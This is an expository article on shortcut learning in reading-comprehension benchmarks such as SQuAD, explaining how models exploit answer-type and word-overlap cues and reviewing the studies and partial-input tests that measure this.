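# Shortcut learning in reading-comprehension benchmarks where all the evidence is visible

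## How reading-comprehension benchmarks work and what counts as a shortcut

Machine reading comprehension is a natural language processing task in which a program answers questions about a text. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of passages, questions and reference answers. They score a model by comparing its answers with the references. A high score is meant to show that the model can read, but from the late 2010s on, several research groups found that surface cues are enough to answer many benchmark questions. For instance, if a question begins with "when" and the passage contains only one date, that date is probably the answer. Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to rely on such cues instead of the skill that the questions are meant to test.

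### Passage, question and answer

Each item in a reading-comprehension benchmark has a passage *p*, a question *q* and an answer *a*. Much of the research on shortcuts uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it by paying crowdworkers to write questions about single Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight each answer in the text, which gave them 107,785 questions on 536 articles. To guard against questions that merely echo the passage, they encouraged the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting from the paragraph.

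Rajpurkar and colleagues give a sample passage about the weather which states that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". They explain that a reader finds the relevant phrase, then works out that "under" refers to a cause, not a place.

SQuAD questions are extractive, meaning that the answer is always a span of consecutive words in the passage. A model answers by giving the positions of the first and last word. A passage of *L* words contains *L*(*L* + 1)/2 possible spans, or more than 11,000 for a typical SQuAD paragraph of 150 words. A baseline that picked at random among the passage's grammatical phrases exactly matched a reference answer only 1.3 percent of the time. A cue that narrows thousands of candidates to one or two therefore helps a model a great deal.

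Two scores are standard for extractive answers, and both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree completely with a reference answer. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced):

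F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the model answers "monsoon trough". Scoring ignores the article "the", so the reference has four words. Both of the model's words are among them, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/4 = 0.5. F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 0.67, and exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest score counts. Human answers lose points in the same way. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against those of the others, they got 77.0 percent exact match and 86.8 percent F1, and most of the disagreements were about inessential words such as "movement of".

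Neither score shows how the model reached its answer. A correct date earns full marks whether the model understood the passage or picked the first date in it.

*A Survey on Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reviews benchmarks with other answer formats. In multiple-choice benchmarks such as RACE, a collection of English exams for Chinese school students, the model picks one option, usually from four, and is scored on accuracy. In free-text benchmarks such as NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and screenplays, the model writes an answer in its own words and is scored automatically on word overlap with a human answer. Some extractive benchmarks also include questions that the passage does not answer, for which the correct response is to give no answer. SQuAD 2.0 has more than 50,000 such questions.

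The models in this research are mostly of three types:

- BiDAF (Bidirectional Attention Flow, 2016) is a neural network that compares every word of the question with every word of the passage, and it learns the task from the benchmark's own training questions.
- BERT (2018) and its relatives, such as RoBERTa, first learn general patterns of language from large amounts of text, after which researchers train them further on a benchmark.
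- Large language models, such as GPT-3 and its successors, take the passage and the question together in a prompt and write out an answer, often with a few worked examples or none in place of training on the benchmark.

### Why visible evidence caused concern

In nearly all of these benchmarks, the passage is static (it doesn't change while the model works on the question) and fully visible (the model receives the whole text at once, including everything needed for the answer). The model never has to decide what to look at next or whether it has seen enough.

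*What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) split the questions of twelve benchmarks into easy and hard ones to measure how much simple cues help in answering them. A question counted as easy if a standard model earned any credit after seeing only the question's first two words, or if the correct answer was in the passage sentence that shared the most words with the question. In SQuAD, 15.7 percent of the questions were hard by this rule, and BiDAF's F1 on those was 45.2, compared with 77.2 on the whole set. The share of hard questions ranged from 12.5 percent in MS MARCO, which uses search engine queries, to 66.4 percent in the harder part of a set of science exams.

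The rule for "easy" is generous, because a model that has found the right sentence must still choose the right words in it. The remaining 84 percent of SQuAD is therefore only an upper limit on what these two cues can solve. Even so, a benchmark score that drops by 32 points once the easy questions are removed is weaker evidence of reading comprehension than it seemed.

Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Interactive Machine Comprehension with Information Seeking Agents* that static, fully visible passages let models find answers by shallow pattern matching. They said this behaviour "limits the generality and usefulness" of the models and suggests that the models do not properly understand the task. To prevent it, they hid most of the passage and made the model search for the information it needed.

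### Defining a shortcut

*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines shortcuts as tricks that use partial evidence to produce an answer, perhaps an unreliable one, without the comprehension skill the question should require. A shortcut question is one that can be answered this way. In the weather example, a model with no notion of cause could still correctly answer "gravity" because it appears next to "falls", which nearly repeats a word in the question.

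This definition depends on how a benchmark's designers intended readers to answer, because evidence is "partial" only relative to that intended method. People can disagree about what that method is, since human readers in a hurry also scan for dates.

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) defines shortcuts differently, as statistical correlations in the data that let a model do well without acquiring all the intended knowledge. The two definitions mostly cover the same cases. But Lai and colleagues' definition applies to a single question and passage, while a correlation exists only across a whole dataset. This makes their definition more useful for working out how many of a benchmark's questions a given trick can solve.

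Shortcuts in reading comprehension are one instance of a wider pattern, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces through image recognition, language processing and game playing. The paper describes a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners, so the network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does very well on new pictures laid out the same way but drops to random guessing when the shapes change places. Detecting such a rule requires an out-of-distribution test, which uses data from a different source, because ordinary benchmarks draw their test and training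 questions from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the opportunity for a shortcut, which lies in the data, from the rule a network learns. They caution that a crude method's surprisingly good benchmark score does not prove that neural networks are incapable of anything better.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate three claims: that a question *can* be solved by a shortcut, that a particular model *used* the shortcut on that question, and that the model has *no other way* to answer it.

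Yuan and colleagues credit Sugawara and colleagues with the observation that models tend to answer "when" questions with the only date in the text. Sugawara and colleagues had given one example of such a question and reported models' scores on shortened questions. That is mainly evidence about the questions, but Yuan and colleagues restate it as a habit of the models, and then take the habit as a sign that the models lack understanding.

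Researchers usually look for shortcuts with a partial-input test, in which they remove part of the question or passage and see whether a model still answers correctly more often than chance. If it does, the remaining part contains a usable cue. Chance-level performance is much weaker evidence that there is no shortcut, as Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber showed in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019). They used natural language inference, a related task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They planted one code word in each sentence, chosen so that the two words together gave away the correct label but either word alone revealed nothing. A model that saw both sentences could therefore get a perfect score without understanding either, and a partial-input test would not detect the cue. For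 the same reason, a partial-input test can miss a cue that links question and passage, such as a word they share.

A partial-input test does not establish whether a given model used the shortcut. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* that a model trained on half the input is a different model from one trained on all of it. Giving half the input to the model trained on full inputs does not help much either, since any odd behaviour may come from the unfamiliar format. Their own test keeps the format intact. They take a question the model has answered, replace its passage with a random one from elsewhere in the dataset, and run the model again. The correct response is now almost always "no answer"; in a manual check, this held for at least 98 percent of the sampled items in each of three reading benchmarks.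 If the model still gives its original answer, it cannot have been using the passage.

Across ten datasets, four tasks and fifteen models, Elazar and colleagues found that reliance on partial input depended mostly on the dataset. They also found that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how much it relies on partial input. On sentence-pair tasks, GPT-3 became more accurate with more worked examples in its prompt, but it also relied less on part of its input.

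Other tests of whether a model uses a cue change the cue and leave the evidence alone. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a paper on models that locate errors in another system's work, researchers usually test this on new examples in which the cue no longer points to the right answer. The paper instead moves a single cue within the same example, so any change in the model's answer must come from the cue. *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow* (2022) takes a more direct approach. It first specifies which words sound reasoning should rely on, then uses explanation methods, which estimate each word's influence on the output, to see which words the model relied on. Larger models relied on the right words more often, but even they seemed to have learned particular word patterns rather than the underlying features of language.

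The hardest claim to support is that a model has no way to answer other than the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, studied inference between sentences. On one dataset, a RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence chose the correct label 70 percent of the time, where guessing among three labels would give about a third. To test whether a model trained on such data still learns to use the first sentence, they collected 600 examples that simple methods had got right and edited the context by hand so that a different label became correct. A RoBERTa model trained on full examples mostly got between 75 and 90 percent of the edited examples right, but only 42 percent on one type of edit. A model that only counts words and short phrases got 16 percent on one dataset and 24 percent on the other.

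These were pairs of short sentences, not passages, so the logic applies to reading comprehension but the figures do not. The training data offered a strong shortcut, and the model still learned to use the rest of the input.

To claim that a model can answer only by using a shortcut, researchers have to test it on questions where the shortcut doesn't help. Lai and colleagues say a model has "learned shortcuts" only if it uses them to answer most shortcut questions correctly and does worse on questions that demand the intended skill. A fair comparison requires the two sets of questions to be otherwise alike, so they wrote each question in two closely matched versions, one with a shortcut and one without.

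How researchers remove the shortcut also affects what they can conclude. If they add a second date to the passage and the model picks it, they learn that the model follows the cue when it conflicts with the evidence. The model may still be able to follow the evidence when no cue misleads it. Even if it fails in both cases, that shows a limit of its training, and a model of the same design trained on different questions may not have the same limit.

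## Answering from the kind of answer the question asks for

Answer-type matching means choosing a phrase because it is the kind of thing the question asks for. It takes four steps:

1. Read the question word, such as "when".
2. Infer the type of answer. "Who" calls for a person, "when" for a date, "where" for a place and "how many" for a number.
3. List the phrases of that type in the passage.
4. Choose one of them.

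If the list has only one entry, the rest of the question is unnecessary.

The idea started as a way to build models. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) proposed a "context/type matching heuristic", which combines the expected answer type with the words around each candidate phrase. Two simple neural networks used this heuristic, and one of them, FastQA, was competitive with far more complex models. The paper cited this as a reason to doubt that the models and benchmarks of the time were as sophisticated as they seemed.

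### The only date in the passage

Sugawara and colleagues illustrate the shortcut with a SQuAD passage about the 2015 film *Spectre*. In the first sentence, hackers target Sony Pictures Entertainment in November 2014 and release details of confidential e-mails. The second sentence mentions memos about the film's production, and in the third, Eon Productions later issues a statement. The question is "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?"

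"When" calls for a date, and "November 2014" is the only time expression in the passage, so it has to be the answer. BiDAF gave this answer to the full question and also to the single word "When".

Now suppose the third sentence dated the company's statement to December 2014. Step 3 would produce two dates, and the word "when" is no reason to prefer either. A model that picked at random would be right half the time, or 1/*n* of the time with *n* dates. To do better, it would have to use more of the question, but it still wouldn't have to understand the question. The first sentence shares the words "hackers", "Sony" and "Pictures" with the question, so a model could choose the date closest to those words. Sugawara and colleagues make the same point, and their test based on the passage sentence most similar to the question measures how often this second cue works.

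The number of questions that count as solvable by answer type depends on how strict the definition is. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) count a question only if its answer is a named entity (a person, place, date or similar item that software can label automatically) and the passage contains no other entity of that type. This rule is easy to apply, but it excludes questions where the answer type only narrows the choice to two dates.

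### Showing a model only the first words

To find out how many of a benchmark's questions a model can answer from such cues, Sugawara and colleagues cut each question down to its first four, two or one words and gave the model the shortened question with the whole passage. They used two neural networks of the period, BiDAF for extractive questions and the Gated-Attention Reader for multiple-choice ones. The table gives F1 for the first three benchmarks and accuracy for the others.

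| Benchmark | Full question | Four words | Two words | One word | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 | – |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 | – |
| QAngaroo | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 | – |
| MCTest | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 25.0 |
| RACE | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 | 25.0 |
| MCScript | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 | 50.0 |

BiDAF kept more than half its score when it saw only the first four words of each question, about a third of the average SQuAD question. But those four words often contain more than the answer type. In the Sony example they are "When did hackers get", and "hackers" points to the right sentence. The shorter versions are a better test of type alone. With one word, BiDAF scored 14.9 F1 and 7.0 percent exact match. One word may be too few, because "what" and "how" indicate little about the type without the next word, as in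 "what year" or "how many". With two words, F1 rose to 25.0, and 22.4 percent of the questions scored at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the threshold at which Sugawara and colleagues treat a question as solved.

By this measure, the question word alone is enough to answer a minority of SQuAD questions. The Sony example shows that the shortcut exists, but most SQuAD questions aren't like it.

Shortening the questions lowered scores less on the other benchmarks, though not always because of answer types. With only one word of each question, BiDAF kept 42 percent of its full score on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, compared with 19 percent on SQuAD. NewsQA's passages average about 700 words, nearly five times the length of SQuAD's, so they should contain more competing names and dates. BiDAF must therefore have learned something else about which phrases tend to be answers.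 Sugawara and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, saying that their test also catches questions that a model solves from typical wording around the answer.

BiDAF's score on QAngaroo hardly changed when the questions were shortened, but these questions are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first "word" names the exact relation, which is far more specific than "who" or "when". The shortened question leaves out the person, so BiDAF could find a country about as well without knowing whose citizenship the question was about.

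Type matching can't explain the results on the multiple-choice benchmarks, because the options are usually all of the right type. On MCScript, which uses stories about everyday activities, the model scored 25.5 points above chance with the full question and 20.9 with one word of it. Sugawara and colleagues infer that the wrong options appear in the passage less often than the correct one, or not at all, so a model can choose the option that the passage mentions. The MCTest result is harder to interpret. The model did slightly better with one word than with the full question, but it did poorly with both, so it may have been unable to use the question.

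### How many questions have only one candidate

The first-words test measures what a model can do with a shortened question. Sugawara and colleagues also took a more direct approach, reading the passages and counting the candidate answers for 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each benchmark. In SQuAD, 23.3 percent of the easy sample and 10.0 percent of the hard sample had only one candidate. Weighting these figures by the sizes of the easy and hard sets gives about 21 percent for SQuAD as a whole. BiDAF solved a similar share of questions, 22.4 percent, from their first two words, but these may not be the same questions, and with samples this small the true share of single-candidate questions could easily be ten points higher or lower.

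Questions with only one candidate answer were rarer in the other benchmarks. They made up 10.0 percent of the easy sample and 3.3 percent of the hard sample in NewsQA, and the multiple-choice samples had none. Across the extractive and free-text benchmarks, BiDAF's score correlated at only 0.15 with whether a question had a single candidate, compared with 0.27 for whether it needed only word matching.

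The "only date" trick applies to even fewer questions. Rondeau and Hazen (2018), in *Systematic Error Analysis of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset*, sorted the 10,570 questions in SQuAD's development set by answer type and found that 9.2 percent had dates as answers. The trick could solve at most that share, even if each of those passages contained only one date. Named entities of all kinds made up 41 percent of the answers. For the other 59 percent, such as noun phrases and clauses, the question word narrows down the choice much less.

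### Whether models tend to pick the only date

Yuan and colleagues write that models "tend" to use the "only date" trick. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* likewise says the first-words test reveals that BiDAF can infer answers by matching entity types. Both statements rest on scores averaged over all question words. To establish a tendency, researchers would need separate results for "when" questions, especially those where the only date is the wrong answer.

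*Machine Comprehension Using Match-LSTM and Answer Pointer* (2016) introduced an early neural model for SQuAD and broke down its results by question word. The model did best on "when" questions and worst on "why" questions, whose answers, according to the paper, aren't limited to any particular kind of phrase. A model that chose answers by matching the type the question asks for would show this pattern. But the model saw the full questions, so "when" questions may also simply be easier to understand.

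The analysis by Rondeau and Hazen is more detailed. They took six systems near the top of the SQuAD leaderboard (BiDAF and two other networks, each as a single model and as a combination of several) and called a question easy if all six answered it exactly. The share of easy questions varied with the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Share that all six systems answered exactly |
|---|---|
| Date | 83.4% |
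| Number | 73.5% |
| Person | 69.7% |
| Place | 69.0% |
| Organisation | 63.2% |
| Not a named entity | 44.4% |

The share of easy questions also fell as the passage contained more entities of the same type as the answer, as expected if models rely on type matching. The effect was modest. Given one easy question and one harder question, both with named entities as answers, picking the one with fewer competing entities would identify the easy one about 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Part of the advantage for dates may also come from the scoring, because a date has clear boundaries, while a longer phrase gives a model more chances to include an extra word and miss an exact match.

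Rondeau and Hazen also give an example in which the only date in the passage is the wrong answer. The question asks when Roman numerals will be used again to denote the Super Bowl number. According to the passage, the National Football League announced on June 4, 2014 that it would suspend the numerals for one game and bring them back for Super Bowl LI. The correct answer is "Super Bowl LI", but all the systems chose "June 4, 2014". A reader who understood the question would hardly choose the date of the announcement. This is better evidence that the systems use the shortcut than the Sony example, where the shortcut and the evidence lead to the same answer, but one example can't show how often this happens.

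From these patterns, Rondeau and Hazen reconstructed a strategy that would produce similar successes and failures: find the phrases of an acceptable type, rank them by how many question words are nearby, and return the top-ranked one. They doubt that the models literally work this way. The strategy uses word overlap as well as answer type, so even if models do follow it, that wouldn't show that they answer from the question word alone.

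Later experiments also suggest that models use answer type alongside other cues. Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions where three cues all led to the right answer: its type, its position in the first sentence of the passage, and its presence in the sentence most similar to the question. They then tested the models on questions where only one cue worked. The models did best when that cue was position, so type was not the cue they learned most readily, but they still did better with type alone than with none of the three.

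### Removing the whole question or the whole passage

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran more drastic partial-input tests in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* For a passage-only model, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned the questions at random. For a question-only model, they made the passage useless, and where the model had to choose a phrase from it, they scattered the candidate answers among random words. They did not change the models' design.

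SQuAD did well in these tests. QANet, a leading model at the time, scored 79.1 F1 on the normal data, 14.8 with only the passage and 4.0 with only the question. Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "unusually carefully-designed". They were less impressed by bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks with templated questions and a total vocabulary of about 150 words. On task 18, a question-only model got 91 percent right, against 93 percent for the full model. The passage-only model matched the full model's 100 percent on task 20 and reached 60 percent on task 3, where the full model managed only 39, so the real questions made learning harder on that task.

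Three other benchmarks ask the model to fill in a missing word, and their results fell between these extremes:

- In the Children's Book Test, the passage is 20 sentences from a story and the question is the next sentence with a word missing. For missing verbs and prepositions, a question-only model did slightly better than the full one (55.7 against 52.5 percent for verbs). This is not surprising, since grammar often determines a preposition.
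- In Who-did-What, the missing word is a person's name from a news article. The passage-only model scored 52.2 percent, compared with 67.0 for the full model. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that models memorise facts about particular people.
- In CNN, also built from news articles, placeholders replace the names. The passage-only model scored 38.3 percent and the full model 77.8, which fits their suspicion about names.

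SQuAD's good result on partial-input tests is consistent with the findings about answer types, because these tests can miss cues that link the question to the passage. A model that is given only the passage has no information about whether the question asks for a date or a person.

However, the passage-only score casts doubt on how much the question word contributes. QANet scored 14.8 F1 on SQuAD with no useful question, and BiDAF scored 14.9 with only the first word. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and because QANet had trained on the mismatched questions, whereas BiDAF was built to read full questions and was given one word. Even so, some of BiDAF's one-word score probably comes from having learned what SQuAD answers usually look like, whatever the question. The gain from one word to two is better evidence that models use the answer type.

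### Adding questions that have no answer

*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) traces this weakness to SQuAD's guarantee that every question has an answer in its passage. A model only has to find the phrase that seems most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports it. SQuAD's designers responded with SQuAD 2.0, which removes the guarantee by adding 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same passages.

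Adding unanswerable questions would not by itself have stopped models from relying on type matching. If a question asks which company began in 1992 and the passage mentions no company, a model can tell from the missing type that there is no answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore told crowdworkers to write questions for which the passage contained a plausible answer of the right type. For example, one passage mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The unanswerable question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", and the plausible answer is the name of the Act. A similar question for the Sony passage would be "When did Sony repair its e-mail system?", with "November 2014" as the plausible answer.

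This made the benchmark much harder. On unanswerable questions, a model gets full marks if it gives no answer and zero otherwise. These questions make up 48.9 percent of the test set, so a model that always named a phrase of the right type could score at most about 51 F1. The best model that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried fell from 85.8 F1 on the old version to 66.3 on the new one, while people scored 89.5. When models wrongly answered an unanswerable question, they chose exactly the plausible answer about half the time. That fits type matching, but 46 percent of people's mistakes also matched the plausible answer. A plausible answer may also be close to words from the question, so we can't tell from these errors which cue misled the model.

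However, the original cue is still there in the answerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues carried these over from the first version without changing the passages, so "November 2014" is still the only date in the Sony passage. Answerable questions make up two thirds of the training set and half of the development and test sets. A model can still use the type to find a candidate, but a phrase of the right type is no longer certain to be the answer, so the model also needs some way of deciding whether to accept it. Lai and colleagues isolate the use of the question word more directly with QWM-Para, a dataset of matched question pairs they wrote.

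Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, repeated the shortened-question test with BERT on SQuAD 2.0 and four other benchmarks. On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored 75.6 F1 with full questions, 22.8 with only the first word and 49.5 with no question at all. A model that never answers would score about 50 on the same questions, so the last figure need not indicate a serious flaw. Sen and Saffari attribute the rise from 22.8 to 49.5 mainly to better results on unanswerable questions. A single word had the largest effect on Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, where BERT scored 50.3 with the first word and 73.5 with the full question.

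A simple program that only matches answer types scored 30.0 F1 on SQuAD 2.0. It returns the first person in the passage for "who", the first date for "when", the first place for "where", and the first organisation, event or work of art for "what". Another program, which ignored the question and always returned the first person, scored 26.7. Both scores probably include credit for unanswerable questions where the program found no suitable phrase and returned nothing. Using the question word therefore added only about 3 points on SQuAD 2.0. It added 12 on Natural Questions and 16 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, so the cue was more useful in benchmarks whose designers had not set out to block it.

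The unanswerable questions also introduced a new cue. Sen and Saffari negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and checked whether BERT still gave the original answer. Models trained on the other four benchmarks did so between 48 and 94 percent of the time, which suggests that they mostly ignored the negation. The model trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so less than 3 percent of the time, but it may have simply learned to give no answer whenever it saw a word like "n't" or "never". Crowdworkers had often made questions unanswerable by negating them, and 85 percent of the training questions containing "n't" and 89 percent of those containing "never" were unanswerable. The new cue applies to fewer questions than the old one did. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions that Rajpurkar and colleagues checked by hand, only 9 percent depended on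 adding or removing a negation.

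## Answering from words shared by question and passage

Word matching means choosing an answer because it stands near words that also occur in the question. It can settle cases that answer-type matching leaves open, such as a passage with several dates. As a procedure, it has five steps:

1. Drop common words such as "the" and "did" from the question.
2. Reduce the other words to their stems, so that "demolish" and "demolished" count as the same word.
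3. Count how many of these stems occur in each sentence of the passage.
4. Go to the sentence with the highest count.
5. In that sentence, take the phrase of the right type that is closest to the matching words.

Here is an invented passage: "The council opened the Harbour Bridge in 1931. Engineers repaired it in 1958 after a flood. The council demolished the crossing in 1990." The table gives the counts for two questions that ask for the same fact in different words.

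| Sentence | "When did the council demolish the crossing?" | "When did the council tear down the bridge?" |
|---|---|---|
| First (1931) | 1 | 2 |
| Second (1958) | 0 | 0 |
| Third (1990) | 3 | 1 |

The first wording leaves the stems "council", "demolish" and "cross". All three are in the third sentence, whose only date, 1990, is the correct answer. The second wording leaves "council", "tear" and "bridge". Two of these are in the first sentence and only one is in the third, so the procedure returns 1931, the year the bridge opened. Word matching works here only if the question uses the passage's own words.

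### Why questions repeat the passage

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote their questions with the paragraph in front of them. Rondeau and Hazen argue that this primed them to turn its sentences into questions. The workers did not need the information themselves, so they could be expected to use the first question that came to mind. A difficult passage should make this worse, because finding one stated fact and rewording it is quicker than understanding the whole text.

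One of Rondeau and Hazen's examples is a dense passage on abstract algebra that describes a commutative ring as "an algebraic structure where addition, subtraction and multiplication are defined". The question asks for the name of such a structure and repeats the description almost word for word. All six systems in their study answered correctly, although most people would find the passage very hard to follow.

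SQuAD's designers disabled copy and paste, but workers could still retype phrases from the passage. Rondeau and Hazen based the priming explanation on their own attempts at writing questions, and they acknowledge that they could not test it. They recommend collecting questions from people who want to know the answer and haven't yet seen a passage. Even then, a keyword search for passages will tend to return ones that repeat the question's words.

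### How often the best match contains the answer

Sugawara and colleagues applied the first four steps of the procedure to real benchmarks and checked whether the most similar sentence contained the correct answer. It did for 76.3 percent of SQuAD questions. The average SQuAD passage has about five sentences, so choosing one at random would succeed about 19 percent of the time.

They then compared BiDAF's scores on questions where the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer with its scores on questions where that sentence did not. For the first group, they also ran BiDAF on that sentence alone.

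| Benchmark | Sentences per passage | Answer in most similar sentence | F1 on these questions | F1 on these, given that sentence alone | F1 on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 82.8 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 70.9 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 72.7 | 45.2 |
| QAngaroo | 57.2 | 4.2% | 49.2 | 74.2 | 49.3 |

For three quarters of SQuAD's questions, BiDAF did slightly better without the rest of the passage. This is not a flaw in itself, because a careful reader would also look for the sentence that contains the answer. Sugawara and colleagues cite a finding by Min and co-authors that a single sentence is enough to answer 92 percent of SQuAD's answerable questions. BiDAF's 66.4 F1 on the other questions is also evidence that it does more than match words, since a program that always took its answer from the most similar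 sentence would score close to zero on them.

NewsQA's question writers saw an article's headline and summary points but not its full text, and the sentence most similar to the question contains the answer 30 percentage points less often than in SQuAD. NewsQA's articles are also much longer than SQuAD's passages, so the hidden text may not explain the whole gap. A random choice among 30 sentences would succeed about 3 percent of the time, so choosing the most similar sentence is about 14 times as good as chance in NewsQA and four times as good in SQuAD. Similarity to the question still helps locate the answer in NewsQA, but there are more competing sentences. BiDAF gained 11 points when the competing sentences were removed.

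Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, examined word overlap between question and passage in 50 questions from each of six benchmarks. They trained a simple classifier to pick out the sentences a reader needs to answer each question. It used only the number of shared words, the longest shared phrase, whether a word or two-word phrase from the question occurred in just one sentence, and the sentence's position. Its F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.66 on DROP, whose questions often require arithmetic, but 0.26 on NewsQA and 0.11 on MS MARCO. On NewsQA it found 68 percent of the needed sentences, but only 19 percent of the sentences it picked were needed.

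Schlegel and colleagues also looked for sentences that resemble the evidence but have a different meaning. In their example, the question asks for the longest touchdown, and the passage mentions a 42-yard touchdown and a 50-yard one that a player "almost" scored. Apart from a few negations, they found no such wording in the six samples. A model that matches words would therefore seldom lose points on these benchmarks for missing such a difference in meaning.

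### How much of the drop on "hard" questions comes from the selection

Sugawara and colleagues classed SQuAD questions as hard if neither their most-similar-sentence test nor their two-word test marked them as easy. These hard questions made up 15.7 percent of the total, and BiDAF scored 45.2 F1 on them.

The two-word test selects the questions that BiDAF gets wrong when it sees only two words of them, and BiDAF's score then falls on those questions. Some of its correct answers from two words were probably lucky. The model is likely to give the same lucky answers when it sees the full questions, so removing those questions lowers its score on the rest.

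This effect can be large on multiple-choice benchmarks. On the hard part of MCTest, the model scored 4.3 percent, while guessing among four options gives 25 percent. Difficulty alone can't explain a score that far below chance. The selection had removed questions the model answered correctly by luck and kept those it got wrong. On QAngaroo, where BiDAF did almost as well with two words as with the full question, its F1 fell from 49.3 on all questions to 2.6 on the hard ones.

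On SQuAD, the most-similar-sentence test alone lowers BiDAF's F1 from 77.2 to 66.4, and this test doesn't depend on any model's answers. The two-word test accounts for the other 21 points of the 32-point drop, but an unknown part of those comes from choosing the questions with the same model that is being tested. Choosing them with a different model would reduce this problem.

The published SQuAD figures also don't fit together. The hard questions are a subset of the 23.7 percent whose answers are outside the most similar sentence. If BiDAF averaged 66.4 F1 on all of those and 45.2 on the hard ones, its average on the remaining 8.0 percent would have to be

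(23.7 × 66.4 − 15.7 × 45.2) / 8.0 ≈ 108

F1 can't exceed 100, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or be defined differently. If the other figures are right, BiDAF scored at least 49 on the hard questions.

There is better evidence that the hard questions differ in kind from the easy ones. An annotator judged samples from both groups without knowing which group each question came from. In SQuAD, word matching was enough for 13 of 22 valid easy questions and 5 of 23 hard ones. Background knowledge was necessary for 5 of the easy questions and 11 of the hard ones. The samples are small, though, and in NewsQA the pattern for word matching was reversed. Sugawara and colleagues advise against using the hard questions as a new benchmark, because filtering can introduce biases.

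### Simple systems that match words

Researchers knew before SQuAD that a program could answer many questions by matching words. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend*, built two large benchmarks from CNN and Daily Mail articles, which come with bullet-point summaries. Each question was a bullet point with a name removed, and the model had to work out the missing name from the article.

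"Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend" tested a baseline that used only word distance to answer questions made by removing a name from a bullet-point summary of a news article. The baseline lined up the gap with each name in the article in turn. For each position, it added up how far every word of the bullet point was from its nearest match in the article, with a maximum penalty of 8 per word, and it chose the name with the lowest total. It got 50.9 percent right on CNN and 55.5 percent on Daily Mail. A system that analysed who did what to whom got 40.2 and 35.5 percent, while the best neural networks reached 63.8 and 69.0 percent.

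Hermann and colleagues had expected the analytical system to do better than the word-distance program. They explain the result partly by the overlap in wording between bullet points and articles, especially in the Daily Mail. One bullet point reads "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown", and the article calls Hanks "good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". The words are easy to align, but the analytical system failed to extract either relationship. They predicted that the word-distance program would do much worse on real questions.

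Word matching also helped on SQuAD, which has real questions. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* started with a plain neural network that scored 58.2 F1. Marking which passage words also occurred in the question raised the score to 71.8. Adding a second, graded mark that also gave credit for related words raised it to 74.9.

This large gain doesn't prove that the network only matched words. Without the marks, it had to process the passage without any information about the question, which would handicap a competent reader too. The paper's other experiments are more informative. A model restricted to answer type and nearby question words scored 56.2 F1, about 20 points below the full system, FastQA. Among the individual answers examined, type and nearby words accounted for 44 of 50 correct ones and 35 of 55 errors. One of the errors was on a question about the date of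 Fresno's record low temperature. The passage gives the date of the high temperature for Fresno and then the date of the record low. FastQA chose the wrong date, although the two were in separate clauses.

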